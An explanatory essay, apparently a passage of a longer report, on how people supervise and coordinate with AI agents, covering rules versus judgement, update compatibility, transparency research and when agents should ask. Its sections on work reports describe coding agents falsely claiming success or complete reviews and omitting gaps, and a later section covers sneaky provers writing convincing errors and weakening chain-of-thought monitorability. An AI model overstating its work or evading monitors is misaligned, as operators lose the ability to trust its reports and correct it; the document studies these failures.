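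Chan found a similar gap in OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a model for coding agents. The report covers sandboxes and the avoidance of destructive actions, but it includes no clear test of whether the model stays within the freedom it has been given or stops to ask for approval when it should, which an operator would want to know before leaving for a meeting.

Guo and Wolfe compared the model's answers with the document, not with what readers of the document expected, so high adherence wouldn't show that people can predict a model, either. The method Popowski and colleagues used would test whether they can. Researchers could give people the document and a realistic request, show them two possible actions, and ask which one the agent will take. A second group without the document would show how much reading it helps.

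### Rules or judgement?

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, because rules can't foresee every situation and may do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on judgement comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It considers clear rules most useful when mistakes would be severe, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would give people a reason to manipulate the model.

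OpenAI gives several reasons for writing specific guidance for its models. A model usually has only the current conversation to work from, and rarely has information about the user's full situation or what other safeguards exist. Specific guidance makes responses to similar requests more consistent. It also gives people something definite to debate, whereas an instruction to be helpful and safe would leave the meaning of those words up to the model. Making models more intelligent doesn't remove this problem, because people disagree about values as well as facts.

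The two companies' approaches still overlap. OpenAI also relies on judgement in unclear cases and expects that explicit rules won't capture everything that matters, while Anthropic keeps rules for high-stakes cases. They disagree mainly about how much written guidance to give for the ordinary cases in between.

Popowski's results suggest that an agent's judgement can be easier to predict than an exact rule, contrary to the usual assumption. Hardly anyone anticipated the comma count, which was an exact rule, while people predicted GPT-4o's judgement of writing quality about 80% of the time or better. Judgement can be predictable when the operator would judge the case the same way. But those comparisons used posts from opposite ends of the ranking, and an operator most needs a rule for cases in the middle, where two sensible people might differ.

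If an agent tidying up the worksheet project has a rule against deleting any file without permission, its behaviour is easy to predict, but the builder has to approve the removal of every temporary file it has created. An agent that uses its judgement might delete its own temporary files and keep the teachers' worksheets, as nearly anyone would expect. But knowing that the agent has good judgement doesn't help to predict what it will do with an old folder called "backup", because the builder could reasonably delete it or keep it. If the folder holds the only copy of last year's worksheets, a wrong guess could mean losing them.

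This favours judgement in clear cases where a mistake would do little harm, and firm rules in borderline cases where a mistake would be hard to undo. Outsiders can also test rules. Chan notes that it is easier to check whether a model ever produces a forbidden kind of content than whether it has balanced two principles correctly. He also warns that pressure to show good results could tempt developers to make their documents vague or leave out the difficult parts, which would raise their scores but make the documents less useful for prediction.

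The most useful rule for the builder may be one they write themselves. Chan suggests that descriptions of behaviour from the businesses that adapt a model could be more useful than those from its developer, because those businesses know their own field. Similarly, a builder who adds "ask before deleting anything in the backup folder" to the agent's instructions knows what the rule covers and why it is there. They still have to check whether the agent follows it consistently, which they can do by running the agent several times on a copy of the project.

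## Should the agent adapt to the person, or the person to the agent?

A builder who writes "ask before deleting anything in the backup folder" has adapted to the agent by spelling out something a colleague might already know. Klein and colleagues wanted agents to do most of the adapting, to fit their operators' needs. But they also warned that an agent that keeps adjusting to its operator's working style may confuse the operator and make them reluctant to adjust in return.

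Suppose the worksheet agent detects that the builder never opens its long reports, so it cuts them to three lines. That same week, the builder decides to start reading the reports to see which outputs the agent has tested, but the short version no longer lists them. Both changes were sensible, but together they made the hand-off worse. Two people who meet in a corridor and step to the same side have a similar problem. They get past each other if one stands still, or if both know a rule such as keeping left.

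### Shneiderman and Maes

In 1997 the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated at two conferences whether people should operate software themselves or delegate to it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman defended *direct manipulation*, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse each step. His team plotted 4,700 cases of young offenders on one screen and saw some unexpected yellow lines. They thought the lines were a bug until they clicked on them and found a group of drug arrests from a single day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate all such patterns. He also thought that people who control a system and can predict what it will do are willing to take responsibility for the result.

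Maes defended software agents that learn a user's habits, act without being asked and keep running while the user does something else. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months. She argued mainly that people have more to do than they can attend to. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would still want someone else to fix it.

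Maes and Shneiderman were closer by the end of their debate. Maes said that agents complement a good interface, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted adaptation "below the table", as in a car engine that adjusts to the temperature while the pedal always does the same thing.

This partly resolves the paradox. The worksheet agent can change how it searches the code every day, because the builder doesn't have to predict that. The contents of its reports should stay the same until the builder agrees to a change. But an agent can't always tell what people rely on. For example, nobody needs to predict which PDF library the agent will choose until a colleague writes code that depends on that choice.

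Later events have favored Maes's view of delegation. Shneiderman said in 1997 that natural-language interaction had not been a success, and language models have since made it one. Most developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that agents reduced their workload. But Maes had deliberately worked on problems where errors did little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page, because she expected it to be very hard to make agents that were always right. An agent that can delete a teacher's worksheets can do more harm, and Shneiderman's demand for predictable, reversible actions applies to it as much as ever. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), which traces today's agent products back to this debate, cites Microsoft's Clippy as an overzealous helper that frustrated its users.

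### Tool or teammate?

In his later book *Human-Centered AI* (2021), Shneiderman argues against the word "teammate" because designers who take human teamwork as their model end up copying human abilities and neglecting what computers do better. For example, one team built a rescue robot that described its video to the operators in text messages, although showing them the video would have given them more information faster. He prefers "supertools" and "tele-bots", devices that people control even when much of their operation is automatic, such as the da Vinci surgical robot and the Mars rovers. He adds that computers are never legally or morally responsible for what happens.

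Many managers have adopted the language he opposes. In a 2025 survey cited by Fortune (2026), 76% of executives saw agentic AI as more like a coworker than a tool. But his worry about responsibility has some support. A user researcher interviewed for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) said that once a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore." Other participants found it productive to treat the model as a teammate when brainstorming, where the output was provisional and a person clearly had the final say.

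The da Vinci robot is a poor model for an agent that works unattended during an hour-long meeting, because a surgeon guides the robot's instruments throughout the operation. An unattended agent has to interpret its instructions, whatever people call it. Klein and colleagues want agents to be predictable and directable. Those requirements also apply to tools, and Shneiderman asks for much the same. The disagreement is over goals. Klein and colleagues think an agent should be able to negotiate goals when the situation changes, while a tool does what its user directs.

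### Agents that had only met themselves

An agent can excel at a task and still be a bad partner if it has learned conventions that people don't share. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen and try to serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, put it in a dish and serve it.

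At the time, researchers often trained game-playing agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistake can only help, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one of the paper's examples, an agent picks an option that would earn 8 points if its partner then made the best move, but the partner doesn't and they get 1. Copies that train together can also settle on private codes that a person wouldn't guess. In the card game Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about them, trained agents used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

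Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a model to imitate the players, and then trained an agent to cook with that model. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with a simulated human, with whom the agent trained with the human model did much better. The same pattern appeared with real people in most kitchens, but it was weaker and only sometimes statistically significant. Much of the gain came from adapting to the other player during the game.

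The experiment also showed a danger of adapting. One planning agent chose its moves by predicting its partner's. It did well when its model of the partner was exactly right, but it could do much worse with an inaccurate model because the players got stuck.

Later researchers tried to prepare agents for a wider range of partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who wants to make tomato soup, even though it takes more moves than onion soup. An agent that has practised only the onion recipe spoils the plan. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on several conventions, and in one kitchen people scored higher with it than with an expert human partner. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) exposed its agents to varied and imperfect partners, and found that this also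 helped them play with 40 real people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and its agent outperformed earlier methods in kitchens it had never seen.

Today's language models don't need most of this special training. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents two hours to write a program that would play well with unfamiliar partners. In one kitchen, an agent trained by conventional self-play scored 172 with its training partner and 36 with a partner from a separate training run. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196.

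When the researchers instead asked for programs that scored as well as possible with copies of themselves, the more capable models wrote programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers. These models were also better at exploiting private conventions. Developers therefore have to ask for compatibility, and can't assume that more capable models will provide it. All the partners in this study were programs, and Chirra and colleagues caution that their results don't show safe or effective coordination with people in real settings.

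### Who crosses first?

When a pedestrian and a driver meet at a crossing, they have a few seconds to decide who goes first, usually without speaking. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and each can speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, both scores drop to zero, then the vehicle loses 100 points and the pedestrian loses 150.

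The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people, who didn't know whether they were playing a person or a simple program. They then replayed moments from these games to five language models, which took over one player for two seconds. A separate network, trained on the human games, estimated the chances of a collision and of crossing first.

Three of the models raised collision risk above the human level without crossing first more often. Another crossed first more often but also took more risk. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer but gave up too many crossings. Telling the models to infer the other player's intentions didn't reliably help. Telling them to put safety first reduced collisions but made them overly cautious.

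By comparing good and bad human games, the researchers identified three norms:

- *Outcome predictability* means that both players can soon tell who will go first. The researchers measured it by entropy, which is 1.58 bits when vehicle first, pedestrian first and collision are equally likely, and 0.57 bits when one of them has a 90% chance and the others 5% each.
- *Value alignment* means that one player claims priority and the other yields. The researchers gave each player an angle from 0° (purely selfish) to 90° (purely altruistic). In smooth games the two angles soon added up to about 90°, for example 20° and 70°.
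- *Advantage awareness* means that the player with the better position or speed usually goes first.

Adding these norms to the prompt made three of the models safer than people, and they still crossed first about as often. Language models were too slow to play live, so people played against small, fast programs trained to imitate one of the models under each prompt.

| The agent with the norms, compared with | Combined score of both players | Agent's own score |
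|---|---|---|
| Agent with no special guidance | Nearly 4 times as high | About 2.5 times as high |
| Agent told to infer intentions | 51% higher | 9% higher |
| Agent told to put safety first | 12% higher | 11% higher |
| Two people playing each other | 43% higher | 24% higher |

Outscoring pairs of people is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent can do well in this game mainly by not crashing. Each collision takes 250 points from the two players combined, and these figures imply that the timid agent also beat pairs of people, by about 28% on the combined score. The result for the agent that inferred intentions is more revealing, because it shows that an agent can model what people want without serving them any better. That agent's own score was close to the best, so most of the shortfall in the combined score fell on the person.

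The norms were the same for every player, which matters for the adaptation paradox. The agent responded to each person's movements but did not invent a new way of crossing for each player. It suited people because it followed conventions they already used, which should also have made it easier to anticipate. In Popowski and colleagues' terms, its behaviour was aligned with what people would do themselves. This approach needs a shared norm, and there is none for naming worksheet files.

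Agents trained simply to imitate the recorded games never performed as well as the agent with the norms. Those trained on only the smoothest games did worse than those also trained on clumsy ones, probably because they never learned to recover from a bad start.

### Meeting a need without flattering

The cook who wants tomato soup has chosen a slower recipe but isn't mistaken about anything, so a good partner fetches tomatoes. Suppose instead that the builder blames the PDF library for the missing line breaks and tells the agent to replace it, but the agent's test shows that the worksheet template removes them before the library receives the text. If the agent replaces the library anyway, it has followed its instructions, but an hour later the line breaks are still missing.

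A better agent would report the test result in a sentence and ask whether to fix the template instead. If the builder still wanted a new library for some other reason, the agent should install it. Operators are entitled to set the goal, but they can be wrong about the cause of a bug. An agent shouldn't behave entirely like a tool in Shneiderman's sense, because a tool wouldn't warn them about the mistake.

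An agent that learns from its operator's approval is especially likely to adapt badly. If the operator approves cheerful reports and rejects ones that contradict their views, the agent will learn to leave out bad news, which can look like successful personalisation to an observer.

A person's agreement with the agent can also do harm. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people received an AI's answer and explanation but could not discuss them. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. In separate data, people who could converse with a model improved even on questions the model couldn't answer by itself. The tasks and systems differed, so conversation may not explain the whole contrast, but the results fit the idea that a partner is more useful when each side can question the other.

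### When an update breaks what people have learned

People also adapt to an agent's faults by learning which of its outputs to check. An update can make that knowledge wrong, even if the new version is better overall. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed judging an update by its *compatibility* with users' earlier experience as well as its accuracy. Compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

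Suppose the old system was right on 80 cases out of 100 and the new one is right on 90.

| | Old system right | Old system wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system right | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| New system wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The new system is right in 72 of the 80 cases the old one got right, so compatibility is 72 / 80 = 0.9. It fixes 18 of the old errors but adds 8 in cases where people had learned to trust the old system.

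Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, and its user knows exactly which 20 it gets wrong and corrects them by hand, so that together they get all 100 right. An update then raises the system's accuracy to 90%, but 8 of its 10 remaining errors are in cases it used to get right. The user still checks only the original 20 cases, so those 8 errors go uncorrected and the team's accuracy falls to 92%. Real users are never this well informed, but those who have learned the old system best are most at risk of missing new errors.

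Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They added a penalty for new errors, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* says that developers can sometimes make an update more compatible without significantly reducing accuracy. It also describes an experiment in which people got worse results with a system after an update that contradicted what they had learned about it.

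The measure treats all cases alike, although a new error does little harm in a case the user checks anyway. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored updates to individual users, which improved the trade-off on average, but the gain varied widely between users. Tailoring would also mean two colleagues could no longer assume their systems made the same mistakes.

Agents need a further adjustment because their results can vary from run to run. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success at each job, a second run will succeed on about 90% of the jobs the first run got right, so its compatibility with itself is 0.9 even without an update. The builder could keep a dozen old jobs and run each several times before and after an update. A job that used to succeed every time and now often fails is a much better warning than a single new failure.

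### What people can usefully write down

People have to adapt to some extent. During one of the 1997 debates, a colleague took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera. He didn't know that it focused on a small area in the centre of the frame, so it focused on the poster behind the speakers and almost every photograph was unusable. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not explaining the camera and partly blamed the manufacturer for the camera's poor feedback.

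Written project instructions are a more lasting kind of explanation, and Park and colleagues identified recording them as one of the stages of supervision. The closest test of how much they can help comes from the card game Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a guide to conventions that human players use, then paired the programs the agents wrote with a bot that follows those conventions. The bot scored 21.05 out of a possible 25 when paired with itself.

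| Model that wrote the program | Score without the guide | Score with the guide |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

One guide, written for people, helped four models. But when the researchers paired these models with other bots, trained on records of human games, the guide raised two of their scores and lowered the other two, all by less than 1.5 points. Instructions help when they describe what the partner does, so a project file that nobody has updated since the team changed its habits may not help.

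The builder's instructions can describe the project or work around a fault in the current agent. "Every worksheet must keep its line breaks on screen and in the PDF" describes the project. It would help a new colleague and will still be true when the builder changes agents. "Never ask for two fixes in one request" is a workaround. It may save time now, but an update could make it unnecessary, and the builder might keep splitting requests for months without realizing it.

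Workarounds also take time to write and maintain. One that takes 10 minutes to write and test and saves 2 minutes per job has saved as much time as it took after five jobs. Retesting 30 workarounds after an update takes an hour, even at 2 minutes each. When most of a project's instructions are workarounds, the operator is adapting to the agent, which is what Klein and colleagues wanted to avoid.

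The work of adapting to an agent is easy to overlook because people are good at it. Riedl and Weidmann analysed how 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. The models' own scores were 32 percentage points apart, but the gap shrank to about six when people worked with them. People whose prompts took more account of what the model knew did better with it, but they did no better alone. Riedl and Weidmann infer that the people were adapting to the models while the models did not adapt to them, though the evidence is indirect and this may not hold for current models. Anyone who saw only the joint scores would have thought the two models nearly equal and missed how much more people were contributing with the weaker one.

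## What makes an agent's work understandable?

People can make up for an agent's weaknesses only if they can tell what it has done. While the worksheet agent works and when it stops, the builder needs to know what it is doing, why, what it will do next, how sure it is, and what it has left undone. Predicting the agent's behavior doesn't answer all of these questions, because a builder may know from experience that it will open the export code but not know what it found there.

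### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, sorted most of these answers into three levels. They were working on military robots for the US Army Research Laboratory, and they started from a theory of *situation awareness*. In that theory, a person follows a changing situation by noticing its elements, understanding what they mean together and projecting what will happen next. The model lists what an agent should show to support each step:

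1. its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes;
2. its reasoning, including the constraints it has taken into account;
3. the outcome it expects, how likely that outcome is, and what remains uncertain.

In a later experiment, a robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers showed its remaining resources at the first level, its priorities at the second, and the effect of its plan on future resources at the third. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, rather than all three levels.

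The model has no level that covers unfinished work. This matters little for a robot on the move, whose mission is plainly unfinished, but it matters much more for a coding agent whose operator comes back after it has stopped. The robot's display is also easier to believe, because a battery gauge measures the battery directly, whereas a language model writes its own account of its work, which can be wrong.

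### Does more information help?

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared more and less transparent versions of an automated system. About half were military, and the rest included studies of driving, civil aviation and nuclear control rooms. None of the nine experiments that measured situation awareness found that transparency reduced it, though several found no effect. The other results depended on what people had to do with the information.

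| What the person did | Experiments | Performance with more transparency | Workload with more transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted or rejected the system's proposals | 6 | Better decisions in three studies, no effect in another, mixed results for speed | No change |
| Supervised the system and stepped in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower, but higher in one study |
| Only watched | 6 | Very little evidence | Mixed |

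A good explanation helps people accept more of the right proposals and reject more of the wrong ones. This is a much better test than how often people follow the agent's advice. Suppose an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right. Its operator accepts 75 of the right ones and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, which makes 85 good decisions. The agent then adds fluent explanations, and the operator now accepts all 80 right proposals but rejects only two of the wrong ones. Acceptance has risen from 85 proposals to 98, but good decisions have fallen from 85 to 82.

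The review includes three nuclear control room experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, which are especially useful because the participants were licensed operators. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled, with extra displays for detail. Operators reported less workload, responded faster when something went wrong and noticed more problems. In the second experiment, spoken messages that explained why equipment had failed improved situation awareness, while messages about what had failed did not.

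In the third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed its current step, alerts, planned actions and history. Operators with these displays noticed fewer problems, checked the system less often and reported no less workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to follow the agent and the plant at once, and that the separate displays distracted them. The agent's wider role may also have affected the results, so the experiment doesn't prove that separate displays are harmful.

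The review supports transparency only moderately. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without expertise in the job, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The studies also measured workload and awareness differently, so the reviewers could describe the direction of the results but not combine them into one estimate of the benefit.

### Extra reading and misplaced trust

Two experiments in the review found that transparency raised workload. In one, people who monitored the robot with the squad took longer looks at its display when it showed more information. In the other, people supervised a robot through a maze. The robot explained each turn by mentioning the obstacle it had seen, and the more transparent version added that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision". This gave people more to read but didn't improve their performance or their understanding of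 the situation, presumably because they could already guess why a robot would turn away from an obstacle.

Information can also save effort. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* gives the example of a robot that tells people what caused abnormal road conditions, so they don't have to guess. According to the same paper, overlong descriptions and complex animations add to the load. An explanation is therefore most likely to be worth reading when it bears on a decision and contains something the operator couldn't easily work out, as did the control room messages about why equipment had failed.

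Chen and colleagues did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since revealing that an agent is unreliable should make people trust it less. They aimed for *calibrated trust*, which matches how reliable the agent is. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), a later summary of their own studies, reported that people performed better with more transparent agents and also considered them more trustworthy. The higher trust is an improvement only if the agents were reliable enough to justify it.

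Wrong advice can mislead people even when it comes with an explanation, as it did in the experiment that Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed. But in several of the studies where transparency improved decisions about proposals, people had criteria or known limits to check each plan against, so they could use the explanation to look for mistakes. A reader who has nothing to compare an explanation with can judge only whether it sounds plausible.

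People can trust even sound evidence too much. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, partly because the code was hard to review. Tests are much better evidence than a confident statement from the agent, but they check only what someone thought to test.

### What agents write when they stop

The operator of an unattended agent often sees only its final report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 such reports from real conversations with developers and compared each with the record of the agent's actions. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported.

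In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and, without checking that it worked, assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine had discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

The researchers also studied 339 faulty claims that agents admitted to after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success. This share may be inflated, because users soon notice a program that doesn't work but may never notice a wrong technical explanation. Dealing with a faulty report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time users spent reading, testing and writing back.

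A report can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of documents or code and report how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers used a generous standard, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Agents still left at least one file uncovered in 774 of 1,140 runs.

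| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted that it had not covered every file | 152 | 20% |
| Left the gap out | 213 | 28% |
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 53% |

In 100 runs each, Grok-4.6 failed to mention the gap in 54 and falsely claimed a complete review in eight, while Claude Opus 5 never merely omitted the gap but falsely claimed a complete review in 36. Operators need different precautions for the two failures, because a direct question about coverage might expose an omission, but an agent that has already made a false claim may repeat it.

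The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. These agents probably missed more defects because they left files unread, and an operator who believes the false claim has no reason to check those files.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the record, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with it, though with so small a sample, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%. Even so, an operator with limited time should spend more of it checking claims of completion than checking an agent's list of what it couldn't do.

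### Two reports on the same job

Suppose the worksheet agent has again worked on the missing line breaks. The preview now keeps them, but the PDF export still loses them in some questions. Here is a poor report of that work:

> Done! Line breaks now work everywhere. I moved the NL handling into the v2 normaliser so both sinks share it, which also takes care of the D3 case. All 48 tests pass and the fix is production-ready. I cleaned up some related code along the way.

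And here is a good one:

> Line breaks now appear in the preview, but the PDF export still loses them in questions that contain a table. I exported five of your worksheets and checked each page. The three without tables were correct. In the two with tables, the export code joins the lines of each cell together. The 48 automatic tests pass, but none of them opens a PDF. I also removed an old spacing setting from the export code, which may move some page breaks. The five PDFs are in the "check" folder. Fixing the tables would change the layout of every worksheet that has one. Should I go ahead?

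A builder who reads only the first two sentences of the good report learns the state of both halves of the request, and so knows that the job is unfinished. The poor report starts with a false claim of success, and nothing after it would make the builder doubt it.

The poor report is also full of labels from the agent's work. "NL" stands for "newline", the "sinks" are the preview and the PDF, and "D3" is a name the agent gave to a problem an hour earlier. The builder has never seen these labels, so they help as little as the piece numbers in the puzzle experiment. The good report uses the builder's own words, such as "preview" and "table".

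Both reports give the correct number of tests, 48, but only the good report includes the fact that no test opens a PDF. This keeps the builder from taking the tests as evidence about the export. The good report also replaces "production-ready" with a description of what the agent checked. A builder whose other worksheets contain pictures can then see that checking five worksheets, some with tables and some without, may not have covered pictures.

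"Cleaned up some related code" doesn't tell the builder what to look for. If a page break moves next week, a builder who read the good report will know where to start. That report also explains why the tables fail and what fixing them would affect, so the builder can answer the agent's question.

The good report is more than twice as long, so brevity alone is a poor goal. It still leaves out the files the agent searched and the ideas it gave up, because the builder has no decision to make about them. An agent that takes over the job later might need some of that detail, which belongs in separate notes.

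A model could write the good report without opening a single PDF. The sentence about the "check" folder may be the most valuable one in it, because the builder can open the files and find out in a minute whether the rest is true.

### Can training make a model easier to check?

Training a model only to get right answers can make its work harder to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family and school mathematics problems. As training went on, the solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution took longer and made more mistakes as training progressed.

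The researchers then tried to train a model whose solutions a weaker reader could check. Their method uses a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. It repeats two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it tries to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it tries to write wrong ones that do.

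The next verifier is then trained on the sneaky solutions and has to learn to reject them. In theory, the process ends with a verifier that accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong solution, however a prover disguises it, though real models only approach this.

The reward that worked best favoured convincing solutions over correct ones. Let *v* be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for solutions to the same problem:

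**reward = +v if v is above zero and the answer suits the role**

**reward = −v if v is above zero and the answer doesn't suit the role**

**reward = −1 if v is zero or below**

A helpful prover therefore gets a reward of −0.3 for a wrong answer that scores 0.3 above average, but −1 for a right answer that scores below average. This pushes the prover to write solutions that the verifier can follow, and may partly explain why it ended up less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. Training worked less well with a reward that put correctness first.

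By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and far more of the solutions were correct. The helpful prover was still less accurate than a model trained only for correctness, a gap known as the *legibility tax*. A later paper reports a gap of 20 percentage points, with the helpful prover at 60% and the other model at 80%.

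People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's solutions as training continued, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. It is a warning about explanations in general, because the same training that taught a model to write clearly for a small verifier also taught it to write convincing mistakes.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. The solver learns only to get the right answer. The translator rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, while keeping the solver's answer.

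| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy almost disappears, but the comparison probably makes the new method look better than it is. In Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game, the model could not reason before writing its solution, which they say could be another main cause of its low score. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator also keeps the solver's answer even when that answer is wrong, so a clearer solution helps only if readers can use it to find the mistake.

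People check less reliably than the theory assumes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can seem coherent from step to step yet skip a critical step that only a stronger model could fill in.

Neither training study involved reports on software work, which rarely has a single correct answer to train against. But the split between solver and translator suits such reports, because the agent could finish the job first and then write it up for the operator. The verifier would need the record of what the agent did as well as its report. Yang and colleagues have built a detector that uses both. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points more than the same model achieved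 when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Developers could use such a detector to warn operators straight away. Using it as a training reward would be riskier, since an agent might learn to write false claims that the detector misses, much as the sneaky prover did.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents also show some of their reasoning while they work. This can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, just as the designers who watched an agent draw could often tell where it was going wrong. A builder who reads "the user wants duplicates removed across all worksheets" can stop the agent before it deletes anything.

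In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor appear to be weakening, based on its tests of models before release. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and some kinds of training make models better at controlling what they write.

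A mistake in the visible reasoning is therefore a good reason for an operator to step in, but finding no mistake there doesn't show that the work is correct. The agent may have deleted questions even if its reasoning never mentions it. The builder can check by comparing the worksheets before and after the run, which doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about its work.

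## When should an agent ask, warn or hand back control?

The builder can discover a wrong deletion by comparing the worksheets before and after a run, but can't prevent it that way. A question from the agent might have prevented it, but would have interrupted the builder's meeting. In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz set out principles for *mixed-initiative* systems, in which either the person or the machine can take the lead. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, say he advocated using decision theory to choose between acting and engaging the user. This means the machine should compare the likely downsides of each option.

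### The basic rule

When an instruction is uncertain, the comparison fits on one line:

**ask if (chance of a wrong assumption × cost of repair) > cost of the question**

Suppose a wrong guess about "duplicates" would take 60 minutes to repair, and a question would take 3 minutes of the builder's time, including getting back into the meeting. If the agent has a 10% chance of being wrong, guessing would lead to 6 minutes of repair on average, so it should ask. If the chance is 2%, the average is 1.2 minutes, so it should carry on. The two options take the same time on average at 5%, which is 3 divided by 60.

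The time needed to repair an error matters as much as the chance of making it. The deleted revision questions took an eight-hour day to put right, so even a 1% chance of that error loses 4.8 minutes on average, which is enough to justify asking. The answer also has to reduce the chance of error enough to justify the time spent asking. If the builder's reply would only reduce the chance of an error that takes an hour to repair from 10% to 6%, asking would save 2.4 minutes on average but take 3.

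An agent with a question can often look for the answer itself, or do other parts of the job while it waits for a reply. Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model of these choices, which shows that asking less often isn't always better. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the agent's records, and the person is available half the time. With the paper's example values, an agent that has nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent that has other work should ask at once, because the person can answer while the work continues. If the person is busy, the agent searches in the meantime and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. Asking at once means the person has to answer 75% of the time, compared with 50% when the agent searches first, but it is still the best policy overall for an agent with other work.

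### Gaps the agent doesn't notice

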